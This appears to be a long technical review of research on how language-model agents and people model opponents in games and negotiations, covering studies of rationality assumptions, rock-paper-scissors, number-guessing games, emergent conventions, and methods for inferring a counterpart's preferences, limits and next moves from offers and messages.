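But text records how people describe behaviour, which isn't always how they behave. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models on 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. A problem might offer a sure $5 or a 60% chance of $10, and many people take the $5 even though the other option is worth $6 on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with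 the option worth more on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be one reason models overestimate people's rationality, since it removes mistakes and bad reasoning from the books and articles that models learn from. People also overestimate each other's rationality. When models and people inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. The models seem to have learned what people expect of one another, including the expectations that are wrong.

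### What changes when the counterpart is an AI

**Training text contains little about the newest models.** A model's training text ends before its release, so it contains nothing about later models. Its information about older models can be misleading. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ten-round rock-paper-scissors in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people. A predictor that relied on that result would badly underrate the models Wang and colleagues tested two years later.

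**Many counterparts may be copies of one model.** Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used an inspection game, in which an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work and an employer chooses whether to check. Copies of a model with the same prompt behaved very similarly, while people differed widely. With human sellers, a buyer's errors partly cancel out, because one seller is tougher than expected and the next is softer. If a thousand sellers use the same model, a buyer's agent that misjudges it can repeat the same mistake a thousand times. But one careful test of the model is informative about all thousand sellers if their scaffolds and instructions are similar.

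**A line of instructions can change how an agent behaves.** As the employee, GPT-4.1 chose to work in 5% of rounds. When Sohail and colleagues had it first predict the employer's move and then choose based on that prediction, it worked in 47% of rounds and earned 50% more, about as much as people did. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned 58% more with this extra step, even though it predicted the employer's moves worse than chance. This was probably because its own choices became harder to anticipate. Instructions about character also have large effects. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o never contributed to a shared pool when its prompt described it as selfish.

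**A developer can replace the model overnight**, while the agent's name and manner stay the same. A human group's customs rarely change that fast.

### Rock-paper-scissors with people and models

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of how people and language models track an opponent. They used existing records of 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple bots. Four language models then played the same bots under instructions that matched the people's as closely as possible. Each model played 20 games against each bot, making 90,000 choices in all.

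Players gained 3 points for a win, lost 1 point for a loss, and got nothing for a tie. The equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, which gives an opponent no pattern to exploit, but the bots had patterns. Some followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's previous move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered the move they predicted.

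Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people. They learned to beat the fixed-rule bots sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. Against the two hardest pattern-seeking bots, people won less often than they would have by playing at random, so the bots were exploiting them. The three models did slightly better than random play. The fourth model, the open-weight GPT OSS 120B, got worse as its games went on, perhaps because it could not make good use of a long history.

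Win rates don't show how the players differed, so the researchers searched for short programs that could predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The search started from a program that gave each move an equal chance. Programs scored higher if they were simple and predicted unseen games well. For each player, the researchers picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

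All the programs had two parts. One learned which moves had scored well, in most cases separately for each combination of the two players' previous moves. The other modeled the opponent, and people and the leading models differed in this part.

| Player | What the program's opponent model records | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows each previous move | 9 |
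| GPT 5.1 | A larger, three-way table of the opponent's moves | 27 |

Suppose an opponent repeats rock, paper, scissors in a cycle. The three-entry model records each move a third of the time, so it can't predict the next one. The nine-entry model soon records that paper always follows rock. The human program can still learn to beat the cycle through the part that tracks which moves win, but it has to try moves in many situations first. This fits the finding that people caught up late.

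The researchers also tested whether a program found for one player could predict another after they refit its parameters to the new player's games. The program found for people predicted the AI models significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were also worse at predicting people. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable. A counterpart model designed around people may therefore have the wrong structure for an AI agent, and refitting its parameters won't fully fix that. One designed around another company's leading model may work well, at least in pure competition. Affonso likewise found little difference between AI models in competitive games.

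Sohail and colleagues found a similar gap in shorter games, where players faced three bots, each of which reasoned about its opponent to a different depth. People's scores fell slightly as the bots became more sophisticated, while GPT-5's rose.

Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the choices, and don't claim that they show what happens inside a person or a model. The human program describes an average. If some people look for cycles and others for repeated moves, a single program for all of them may look simpler than any individual's thinking. Copies of one model are much more alike, so averaging hides less.

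Rock-paper-scissors also leaves out most of what matters in a negotiation. One player's gain is the other's loss, so neither risks losing a deal that would benefit both, and the players exchange no messages. A game of 300 rounds also gives far more time to find a pattern than the negotiations in Shapira and colleagues' study, which the hackathon agents usually finished in three to six rounds. The results are more relevant to a retailer's agent that deals with the same buyer's agent hundreds of times. If the buyer's agent always raises its offer by $20 after a refusal, a retailer's agent that runs on a recent model will probably detect the pattern.

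### Patterns and motives

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models predict the choices of players with motives such as greed or risk-aversion. The best models were nearly as accurate as people. But people used what they learned about a player's motives, while the models' accuracy did not improve over the rounds. The models also failed to recognise a player's motives and use them to predict the same player's choices in a different game.

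This seems to conflict with how quickly Gemini and GPT 5.1 learned to beat the bots. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) also reports that models detected a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Part of the difference may be that a bot's rule is visible in the order of its moves, whereas greed may lead to different choices when the payoffs change. The studies also differ in which models they used and whether those models were playing or only predicting.

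If a buyer uses a language model to predict what a seller's agent will do, it is safer to assume that the model will predict repeated behavior better than behavior that depends on the agent's motives. The model may detect that the agent drops its price by $15 every round. It is less likely to infer that the agent avoids risk and will therefore refuse a long warranty. Asking the model to state the agent's likely motive and apply it to the new issue might help, but these experiments don't test that.

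### Telling an agent whom it faces

An agent's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks its opponent is a person or an AI. One way to measure this is a game in which players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they all guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium, so a low guess suggests that a player expects the others to reason carefully.

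In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave this game to 28 models, describing their opponents as humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". For 24 of the 28, the median guess was lower against other AIs than against humans. GPT-5's fell from about 22 to 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 20 to 9. Adding "like you" made little further difference. Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness, but a general belief that AIs are logical would explain most of it.

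That belief was also too strong. If all 28 models had entered their median guesses for AI opponents in one game, the average would have been about 8 and the winning number about 5. The 13 models that guessed 0 would have lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which guessed 5. Without the seven models that Kim classes as lacking self-awareness, mostly older or smaller ones, the winning number would fall only to about 3.

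It is less clear whether models also expect too much of people in this game. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) repeated classic experiments with five models, describing the original human players to them as their opponents. The models mostly guessed lower than the people had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* concludes that models often play "too smart" and lose. But a good player should guess below the human average, so it would be fairer to compare the models' guesses with the winning number.

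Undergraduates from various faculties guessed 36.7 on average, which makes the winning number about 24.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came close, averaging about 22. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were clearly too low at about 16 and 15, and Llama 4 Maverick was far too low at 3. Against first-year economics students, however, the winning number was about 19.5, and four of the five models guessed too high. The guess of about 20 that Kim's models typically made against humans also looks reasonable by this standard. The evidence that models overestimate how rational people are is therefore stronger for gambles than for this game.

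People also expect LLM opponents to be rational and cooperative in strategic games (*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 2025). When a person or an agent faces an AI, each side may therefore choose moves suited to a more rational opponent than the one it faces.

None of these experiments involved haggling, but they suggest that a seller's agent may bargain differently if it thinks the buyer is a person than if it knows the buyer is an AI. A predictor would therefore also need to estimate what the agent believes about the buyer. That belief matters even if it is wrong, and it often could be, since many agents don't disclose what they are.

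### The language of the prompt

A seller's agent might have instructions in Vietnamese but write to the buyer in English. Huynh and colleagues tested whether a prompt's language affects cooperation, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Three copies of a model each decided whether to put 10 points into a pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally among them. If the multiplier is 2, an agent gets back only 6.67 points from its own contribution of 10. Each agent therefore gains by keeping its points, but all three do better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

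Agents whose prompts described them as cooperative contributed more when prompted in English than in Vietnamese. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, at 29 percentage points, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that each language brings cultural associations from the training text, but their evidence is weak. In their main analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, they report that constant defection was most common with Arabic and Vietnamese prompts. But in their appendix, they report that it was most common with English prompts and that Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation. They also had no human players for comparison. In one Vietnamese condition, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the payoffs and maximise its penalties, which looks like a comprehension error rather than a cultural difference.

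A buyer who suspects that the seller's agent has a Vietnamese prompt should therefore use one in trials, rather than assume that the agent will bargain as Vietnamese people do.

### Conventions among agents

Groups of AI agents can also develop their own customs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, define social conventions as unwritten, arbitrary patterns of behaviour that a group shares, such as greeting with a handshake. They created groups of 24 copies of a language model and repeatedly paired two copies at random. Each copy picked one of ten letters, gaining points if its partner picked the same letter and losing points otherwise. Each copy could see its last five interactions, but its prompt did not mention a wider group.

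With all four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter. For three of the models, this happened within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 copies also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual copies' first choices showed no significant bias. In one such test, with only the letters M and Q, a copy chose M 85% of the time after a certain history of two interactions, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same history with the letters swapped. Differences like this built up as copies met and pushed groups towards one letter, an effect that testing a single agent's first choice would have missed.

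A convention could also change. When Ashery and colleagues added enough agents that always used another letter, the rest of the group switched to it. The number needed depended on the model and on how strongly it favoured the existing letter.

Agents that often trade with each other might develop similar customs, such as a standard discount for collecting an item the same day. A predictor would need records from that market to learn of such a custom, because neither knowledge of human markets nor a test of one agent alone would reveal it. These customs may not develop, though, because a buyer and a seller want different prices, whereas both sides in the letter game gain by matching. Agents also need some memory of earlier deals to form a convention, and an agent that starts afresh with every buyer has none.

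### Which human knowledge carries over

Knowledge of what words and tactics mean carries over best from people to AI agents, because models learned to bargain from human text. In the house-price talks of *LLM Rationalis?*, models used familiar human tactics such as starting from an extreme price, justifying it and conceding gradually. Some also invented alternative offers, which GPT-o4-mini did in 7% of talks, compared with 3% for people. Someone who knows these tactics from human sellers can recognise them in an agent's messages.

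Human experience is less reliable for predicting how an agent's situation will affect its price. In the same study, selling agents with no other buyers and little time still opened at the top of the range, although we would normally expect a seller in that position to ask for less. GPT-4.1-nano settled at a median of $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer had the stronger position. Newer models may respond more to their circumstances, as the supply-chain agents did to patience.

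Language models probably resemble people more in their preferences than in their mistakes. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models experiments from psychology and economics designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. A predictor could therefore expect a recent model to have some human-like dislike of risk, but shouldn't count on it to misjudge probabilities the way people do. Prompting the models to decide rationally reduced their biases, so even their preferences are not fixed.

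Judging an agent's ability from one good performance is riskier still. A person who explains a laptop's battery wear clearly can probably work out whether a $40 warranty is worth including. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, the researcher Ashesh Rambachan says that such generalisation "breaks down" because models don't have people's patterns of expertise. A fluent message is therefore weak evidence that the agent's next price will be sensible.

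Suppose the seller's agent writes, "I've had this laptop since college and I'd hate to let it go cheaply." The message signals resistance to a low offer, as it would from a person. If a person wrote it, it might also reveal an attachment that raises the lowest price they would accept, but the agent's lowest price may be a number in its instructions, unrelated to the story.

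## Working out what a counterpart wants from its offers

A seller's agent's offers for a laptop are more closely tied to its instructions than what it says about the laptop. It has to make an opening offer, concede on some terms before others, and stop before it passes its limit. Researchers use the sequence of offers to estimate how much a party cares about each term and the worst deal it would accept. Their methods all rely on assumptions about how the party makes concessions, and those assumptions may not hold for a language-model agent.

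### Scoring a deal with several terms

Suppose the laptop's price can be $900, $850 or $800, the buyer can collect it this week or next, and the warranty can last zero, three or six months. Most methods describe the seller's preferences with an additive utility function. Utility here is a payoff scaled so that the best possible deal scores 1:

*U*(deal) = *w1* × *v1* + *w2* × *v2* + … + *wn* × *vn*

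Each weight *w* measures how much an issue matters, and the weights add up to 1. Each option score *v* rates the proposed option on that issue from 0 to 1.

Say the seller's weights are 0.5 for collection, 0.3 for price and 0.2 for warranty. Collection this week scores 1 and next week scores 0. The three prices score 1, 0.5 and 0, from highest to lowest. The three warranties also score 1, 0.5 and 0, with no warranty scoring 1. A deal at $850 with collection this week and a three-month warranty is then worth 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.75. A deal at $900 with collection next week and no warranty is worth 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. This seller would therefore take $50 less and give a three-month warranty to get rid of the laptop sooner.

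The formula treats the issues as independent, so it can't express that early collection is worth more to the seller if the buyer also pays in cash. Baarslag and colleagues describe richer functions that can, but these have more unknowns to estimate from the same few offers.

### Counting which terms change

The simplest way to estimate the weights is to count how often each issue changes and how often each option appears in the offers. If the seller's agent rarely changes an issue, that issue probably matters to it, and if it often proposes an option, it probably likes that option. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for the standard version. Each time an issue stays the same from one offer to the next, its score rises by 1 − *t*, where *t* is the fraction of the available time that has passed.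 An issue's weight is its score divided by the sum of all the issues' scores. An option's score is the number of times it has appeared, divided by the count for the most frequent option on that issue.

In a ten-round negotiation, the seller's agent might make these four offers:

| Round | Price | Collection | Warranty | Issues that stayed the same | Added to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | This week | None | – | – |
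| 2 | $900 | This week | 3 months | Price, collection | 0.8 |
| 3 | $850 | This week | 3 months | Collection, warranty | 0.7 |
| 4 | $850 | This week | 6 months | Price, collection | 0.6 |

Collection ends with a score of 2.1, price with 1.4 and warranty with 0.7. The estimated weights are therefore 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, close to the true 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The method's option scores are less accurate. The three-month warranty appeared twice and the others once, so the method scores it 1 and "no warranty" only 0.5, although the seller likes having no warranty best. If the agent had moved its price from $900 to $895 and then $890, the method would count two changes and give price little importance, even though both changes were small. The method works best when each issue has a few distinct options.

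The counting method assumes that a party only proposes deals it would accept, and that it concedes over time, starting with the issues it cares about least. The amount added to an issue's score shrinks as the deadline approaches, because a party under pressure may concede even on issues it values. A more cautious version compares blocks of several offers and raises an issue's score only if the issue stayed the same while the party conceded overall. Counting is crude but still in use. The negotiating program *ChargingBoul* (2025), for instance, updates its estimates this way after every bid.

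### Reweighting hypotheses

The Bayesian method starts with a list of possible preferences and evaluates how well each explains the counterpart's offers. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) sets out a four-step version that much later work builds on.

1. List every possible ranking of the issues and turn each ranking into weights. With three issues, the weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Combine these with simple shapes for the option scores, such as "lower is better", "higher is better" or "best at one point in between".
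2. Give each combination a starting probability, equal for all if nothing is known about the party.
3. After each offer, calculate what it would be worth to the party under each hypothesis. Compare this with what the party should be asking for by now, which Hindriks and Tykhonov assume falls by 0.05 per offer from a starting value of 1.
4. Multiply each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood of a mismatch that large, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

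Under the assumed rate of concession, the seller's fourth offer should still be worth 0.85 to it. If the seller cares most about collection and least about warranty, the offer is worth 0.67. If it cares most about warranty and least about collection, the offer is worth only 0.33, which would be implausibly generous so early. The first hypothesis therefore becomes more probable and the second less so. The opening offer can't distinguish between them, because an offer that asks for the seller's best option on every issue is worth 1 to it whatever the weights.

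Unlike counting, this method needs an explicit model of how fast a party concedes. If a seller concedes faster than assumed, the method will overestimate how much the seller values the terms it has kept. The method also needs much more computation as the number of issues grows. Three issues with three possible shapes each give 162 hypotheses, and ten issues give more than 200 billion, so Hindriks and Tykhonov also offer an approximation that estimates each issue separately.

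In one test, a dealer's program that used the Bayesian method reached a deal worth 0.83 to the dealer and 0.76 to the buyer. A program that conceded without estimating the buyer's preferences reached one worth 0.64 and 0.56. The estimates evidently helped find terms that suited both sides, but the researchers did not measure how close they were to the buyer's true preferences.

### A high limit or a slow concession

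Price alone poses a harder problem. A seller that has barely moved might be near its limit, or might be saving its concessions for the end. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), described a family of strategies in which offers depend only on time. For a seller that opens at 100, has a limit of *r* and must finish by round 10, the offer in round *t* is:

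offer(*t*) = 100 − (100 − *r*) × (*t* / 10)^(1/*b*)

The number *b* sets the pace. At *b* = 1, the price falls by the same amount each round. Below 1, the seller holds firm and drops late, a style that negotiators call Boulware. Above 1, it concedes early. Compare a seller that has a high limit and concedes steadily with one that has a low limit and concedes late:

| Round | *r* = 80, *b* = 1 | *r* = 60, *b* = 0.5 | Difference |
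|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 98.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 92 | 93.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 6 | 88 | 85.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 84 | 74.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

Real agents don't follow a curve exactly, so the buyer's predictor needs an error distribution. We can assume that each offer misses the seller's curve by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4, so about two thirds of offers fall within 4 of the curve. The likelihood of an offer is then proportional to exp(−error² / 32).

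The predictor starts by giving each seller a 50% probability. In round 5, the offer is 90, exactly what both curves predict, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probabilities stay at 50%. An offer of 93 or 86 would not have changed them either, because it would have differed from both predictions by the same amount.

In round 8, the seller asks for 76. This is 8 below the steady seller's curve, for a likelihood of exp(−64/32) = 0.135, and 1.6 above the late conceder's, for a likelihood of exp(−2.56/32) = 0.923. The probability that the limit is 60 becomes 0.923 / (0.923 + 0.135), or 87%. If the starting probability of a steady seller had been 75%, based on records of the seller's model, the same two offers would have raised the probability of a limit of 60 to only 69%.

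The curves differ slightly before round 5, but by less than the typical error. Even if all five early offers fell exactly on the late conceder's curve, the probability of a limit of 60 would reach only 63%. If the error had a standard deviation of 1, the same offers would raise that probability above 99.9%. A predictor can therefore work out the limit early when the counterpart is a simple program that follows the formula to the cent, but not when it is a language model that picks round numbers. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that overestimating how closely the other party follows the assumed concessions can lead to wrong conclusions.

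Having only two hypotheses also makes the problem look easier than it is. For any limit below 90, some value of *b* gives an offer of exactly 90 in round 5, so that offer alone can't identify the limit. In principle, one more offer is enough, but small differences in that offer greatly change the result. If the seller asked for 92 in round 4, its limit is 80. If it asked for 93.6, its limit is 60, and if it rounded that to 94, the formula gives a limit of about 51.

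If the deadline is also unknown, even perfectly regular offers may not reveal the counterpart's limit. A seller that drops by 2 every round could be heading for 80 in round 10 or for 60 in round 20, and its offers up to round 10 would be the same in both cases. Baarslag and colleagues describe methods that estimate the limit and the deadline together, but these assume a particular relationship between the two. Zeng and Sycara's method, the oldest and most popular for estimating a limit, instead takes its candidate limits and their starting probabilities from earlier negotiations.

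Language models may not follow this family of curves. *LLM Rationalis?* describes both their offers and people's with an S-shaped curve and measures how suddenly the concessions come. A seller on such a curve concedes little at first, then a lot, then little again. A predictor that expects steady concessions could mistake the slow start for a high limit.

### How well language models infer preferences

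A language model can also estimate a counterpart's preferences directly from the list of offers. Kuru and colleagues tested this with eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had four conventional negotiating programs play each other in five settings, such as buying a car or planning a holiday, with between 240 and 625 possible deals. There were 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds each, and 23 ended without a deal. Each model saw one side's offers and the time left when each was made, and had to estimate the weight that side gave every issue and the score it gave every option. Estimating both sides of each negotiation made 120 tasks.

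The researchers then ranked all possible deals by the estimated preferences and by the true ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. They also calculated the typical error in a deal's utility, on the scale from 0 to 1. The averages below weight the five settings equally. The two sides' interests conflicted most in the Island setting.

| Predictor | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, Island only | Typical error |
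|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, standard version | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Counting, blocks of offers | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

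On average, simple counting ranked deals slightly better than any of the eight language models, although Kuru and colleagues conclude that the models generally do better in most of the settings. Counting's lead comes from the Island setting, and without it o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are narrowly ahead. Island has eight issues with two options each, which may suit a method that only registers whether something changed. Counting was also much more consistent on Island, where its correlations had a spread of 0.05 around their average, compared with 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

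Several models were better at estimating how much a deal was worth. A buyer that only has to choose which of two offers the seller would like more needs to rank them correctly. To judge whether the seller would prefer an offer to walking away, the buyer also needs to estimate how much the offer is worth to the seller, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lower error could matter more there than its weaker ranking.

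The test conditions made prediction easier for every method. All four programs used the kind of concession strategies that counting assumes. The prompt also gave the language models the main idea behind counting, that early offers show a party's ideals and that issues which rarely change matter more. Newer language models may do better than the old ones tested here, but they would still have to handle counterparts that concede less regularly than these programs did.

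### Modelling the reasons behind a move

Preferences and a concession curve leave out much of what might drive a language-model agent, such as its beliefs about the buyer. In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose Structured Opponent Modeling, which tries to include such factors. Before making a prediction, the method diagrams how the counterpart decides, using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects.

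The diagram starts with an arrow from everything the predictor can observe to the counterpart's action. After each move, a language model writes a short explanation of what the counterpart might have been thinking. A second call to the model turns the explanation into a chain, which in the laptop case could be "buyer mentions a cheaper laptop → seller believes the buyer may leave → seller lowers the price". If the middle step matches one already in the diagram, the method adds one to that step's count. Otherwise, it adds the new step to the diagram. The method keeps only the steps with the highest counts.

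To predict the next move, the language model works through the diagram in order. It first estimates whether the seller now believes the buyer may leave, then predicts what a seller with that belief would do. At each step, the method gives the model similar examples from earlier rounds against the same counterpart. The method stores only examples that led to correct predictions.

Cao and colleagues tested the method in three games, none of them a negotiation. One was a version of the number-guessing game that Kim used, with 80% of the average as the target instead of two thirds. Agents with the method won 53% of these games on average across seven kinds of opponent, compared with 45% for the best alternative, which reasons about how many steps ahead others are thinking. In an auction for water, they survived 7.8 rounds on average, against 7.1 for the same alternative. They also won more often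 in a word game with hidden roles. The researchers then added the parts of the method one at a time in the number game:

| Version | Prediction error | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With arrows from observations to action | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate reasons | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarely used steps removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples from earlier rounds | 25.3% | 61% |

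Most of the gain in accuracy came from the diagram with plain arrows and no reasons. Adding reasons reduced the error by only 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 32 points. This may be because only the closest guess wins the game, so a slightly better prediction can turn many near misses into wins. A price negotiation doesn't reward small improvements so heavily, so the benefit there could be much smaller.

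Another agent can reuse the finished diagram and examples. When Llama 3 8B, a small model, received the ones GPT-4o had built against one opponent, its prediction error against that opponent fell from 76% to 46%, and its win rate rose from 7% to 31%. A company with many buying agents could therefore study a common seller's agent once and share the result among them.

The method does not establish that its "causal" links are causal. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows are patterns inferred from observation, and that they have not verified them as the counterpart's real mechanisms. A correct prediction doesn't verify them either. If the seller's agent lowers its price every round whatever the buyer says, the chain about the cheaper laptop will still predict correctly and accumulate examples, even though the buyer's remark has no effect. The buyer could test this by not mentioning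 the other laptop for a round and seeing whether the price still drops.

### Bluffs and contradictory messages

Messages can reveal preferences faster than offers. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) adds messages to the Bayesian method. A language model turns each message into a simple claim, such as "collection matters to us". Each hypothesis about a party's preferences gives that issue a weight, and the method uses this weight as the probability that the party would make the claim. It then multiplies this probability by the likelihood of the offer under the same hypothesis.

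They tried this in simulated talks between six parties about building a sports facility, with 500 negotiations per method. Adding messages reduced the average squared error of the lead party's estimates from 189 to 159. When every party used the method, all six agreed in 62% of negotiations, compared with 56% when they used offers alone and 37% when they made no explicit estimates. But messages can also make a good estimate worse. The error fell from 324 to 201 for the environmental group and rose from 112 to 159 for the mayor.

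The method assumes that claims are broadly truthful, and Konishi and colleagues leave bluffing to future work. Suppose the seller's agent in the laptop example bluffs that warranty matters most to it. With the ranking weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, this claim is three times as likely if warranty ranks first as if it ranks last. The method treats every message as new evidence, so making the claim three times multiplies the odds of first over last by 27. The agent's willingness to extend the warranty in rounds 2 and 4 suggests that warranty matters less to it, but a few false claims could outweigh that evidence.

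Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a measure of reliability that falls when a party's words don't match its offers. In a simple version, the predictor could assume that half of all claims are true signals and half name an issue at random. One claim about warranty would then multiply the odds by about 1.7, and three by 4.6. Counting repeated claims only once would reduce their influence further.

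When words and offers disagree, the offers usually deserve more weight, because the other side might accept them. A seller can pretend to care about the warranty without committing to anything, but if it proposes a six-month warranty, it may have to provide one. Offers can mislead too, since an agent can refuse to move on an issue it cares little about so that it can give way later in return for a large concession.

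A buyer can test a suspected bluff by changing one term at a time. If the seller's agent has just proposed $850, collection this week and a three-month warranty, the buyer can offer the same deal with collection next week. Baarslag and colleagues describe a learning method that treats a refusal as a sign that the changed term matters. One refusal is weak evidence, though, because the agent might refuse just to see whether a better offer follows.

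### Counterparts without stable preferences

All these methods assume that there are fixed preferences to find. But even if an owner has fixed preferences, the agent may not act on them consistently. *GENEGO*, which presents a more disciplined negotiating agent, reports that agents built from a single prompt tend to forget earlier offers, contradict themselves and give away value just to keep the conversation moving. A predictor using these methods would treat each of these mistakes as evidence of what the owner wants.

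In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate car sales with ten terms, giving each side random weights for how much each term mattered. The final deals depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on those weights. Telling agents what the other side wanted did not reliably help them, though they understood it well. If a seller's agent behaves like this, its offers partly reflect the first price proposed, as well as what its owner wants. Weights inferred from one negotiation may then fail to predict its offers in the next, where the opening price is different, even though the owner's wishes haven't changed.

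The Bayesian method gives some warning of an erratic counterpart. If the probabilities stay nearly equal after many offers, none of the hypotheses explains the behaviour well. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest that an agent could then hold firm and wait for an acceptable offer. The warning doesn't work when the opening price consistently influences the counterpart, because its offers may still fit one of the hypotheses well. If the buyer meets the same agent more than once, comparing negotiations with different opening prices would reveal the influence.

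A limit can also change during the talks. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) points out that methods that adapt to an opponent's offers generally assume fixed limits, but market prices can move during a negotiation. If another buyer offers $700 for the laptop in round 6, the seller's limit rises from $650 to at least $700. The first five offers reflect the old limit, so a predictor that gives them full weight will keep predicting a price the seller will no longer accept.

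## Predicting the next move from a few earlier games

A buyer's agent can also predict a seller's next move without working out what the seller wants. It compares the current negotiation with earlier ones, a few involving the same seller's agent and many involving other agents. In the most detailed test of this approach, Shapira and colleagues gave a predictor up to 16 complete games played by an agent it had not encountered before, then used it to predict that agent's moves in other games.

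### The games and the agents

The games come from GLEE, a public test environment in which two agents exchange offers and messages over simulated money. Its bargaining game is Rubinstein's, except that some versions end after 12 rounds and delay doesn't always reduce both sides' payoffs. In its negotiation game, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of one item, as in the laptop case, and either can walk away. Each side knows the other's discount factor or valuation only in some versions.

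The researchers tested both response prediction (will the agent accept?) and proposal prediction (what will it offer next?).

The training data came from a tournament among 13 language models from six companies, with more than 60,000 games and 197,000 decisions to accept or refuse. All 13 agents had the same instructions, so they differed only in their language model. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2, which are now old.

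The test agents were the 91 from the student hackathon, with each team's revised versions counted separately. They ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, neither of which was used in the tournament.

This makes the test demanding. A predictor might learn from the tournament that one company's model refuses offers that another's accepts, but that doesn't help it distinguish agents that share a model. A student's agent might also be coded to refuse any share below 45%, a rule no tournament agent had. To do well, a predictor must learn something about bargaining that holds for both groups, or adapt quickly to each new agent.

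### One row for each decision

The method turns every decision into a row of a table. If the laptop's seller had just received an offer of $700, the row might look like this:

| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Game state | Round 3 of 10; offer of $700; seller refused $640 in round 1 |
| Dialogue | "I can collect it today", turned into numbers |
| Hidden state | Numbers from inside a small language model that has read the game so far |
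| Identity marker | This seller's agent |
| Outcome | Accepts or refuses (to be predicted) |

The game state has 24 columns in bargaining and 25 in negotiation, covering the rules, the current offer, and the offers and replies from up to five earlier rounds. A small program converts the current round's messages into 384 numbers that reflect their meaning, and a standard statistical method reduces these to five.

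The hidden state is the most unusual part. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, and the last layer's numbers determine the next word. Shapira and colleagues gave the public record of the game to a small model, such as Gemma-2-2B, which they call the Observer. The prompt stopped just before the word "accept" or "reject", so the model's internal numbers should reflect any information it had computed about the decision. They discarded the model's answer and kept the numbers from layers 60% to 90% of the way through the stack.

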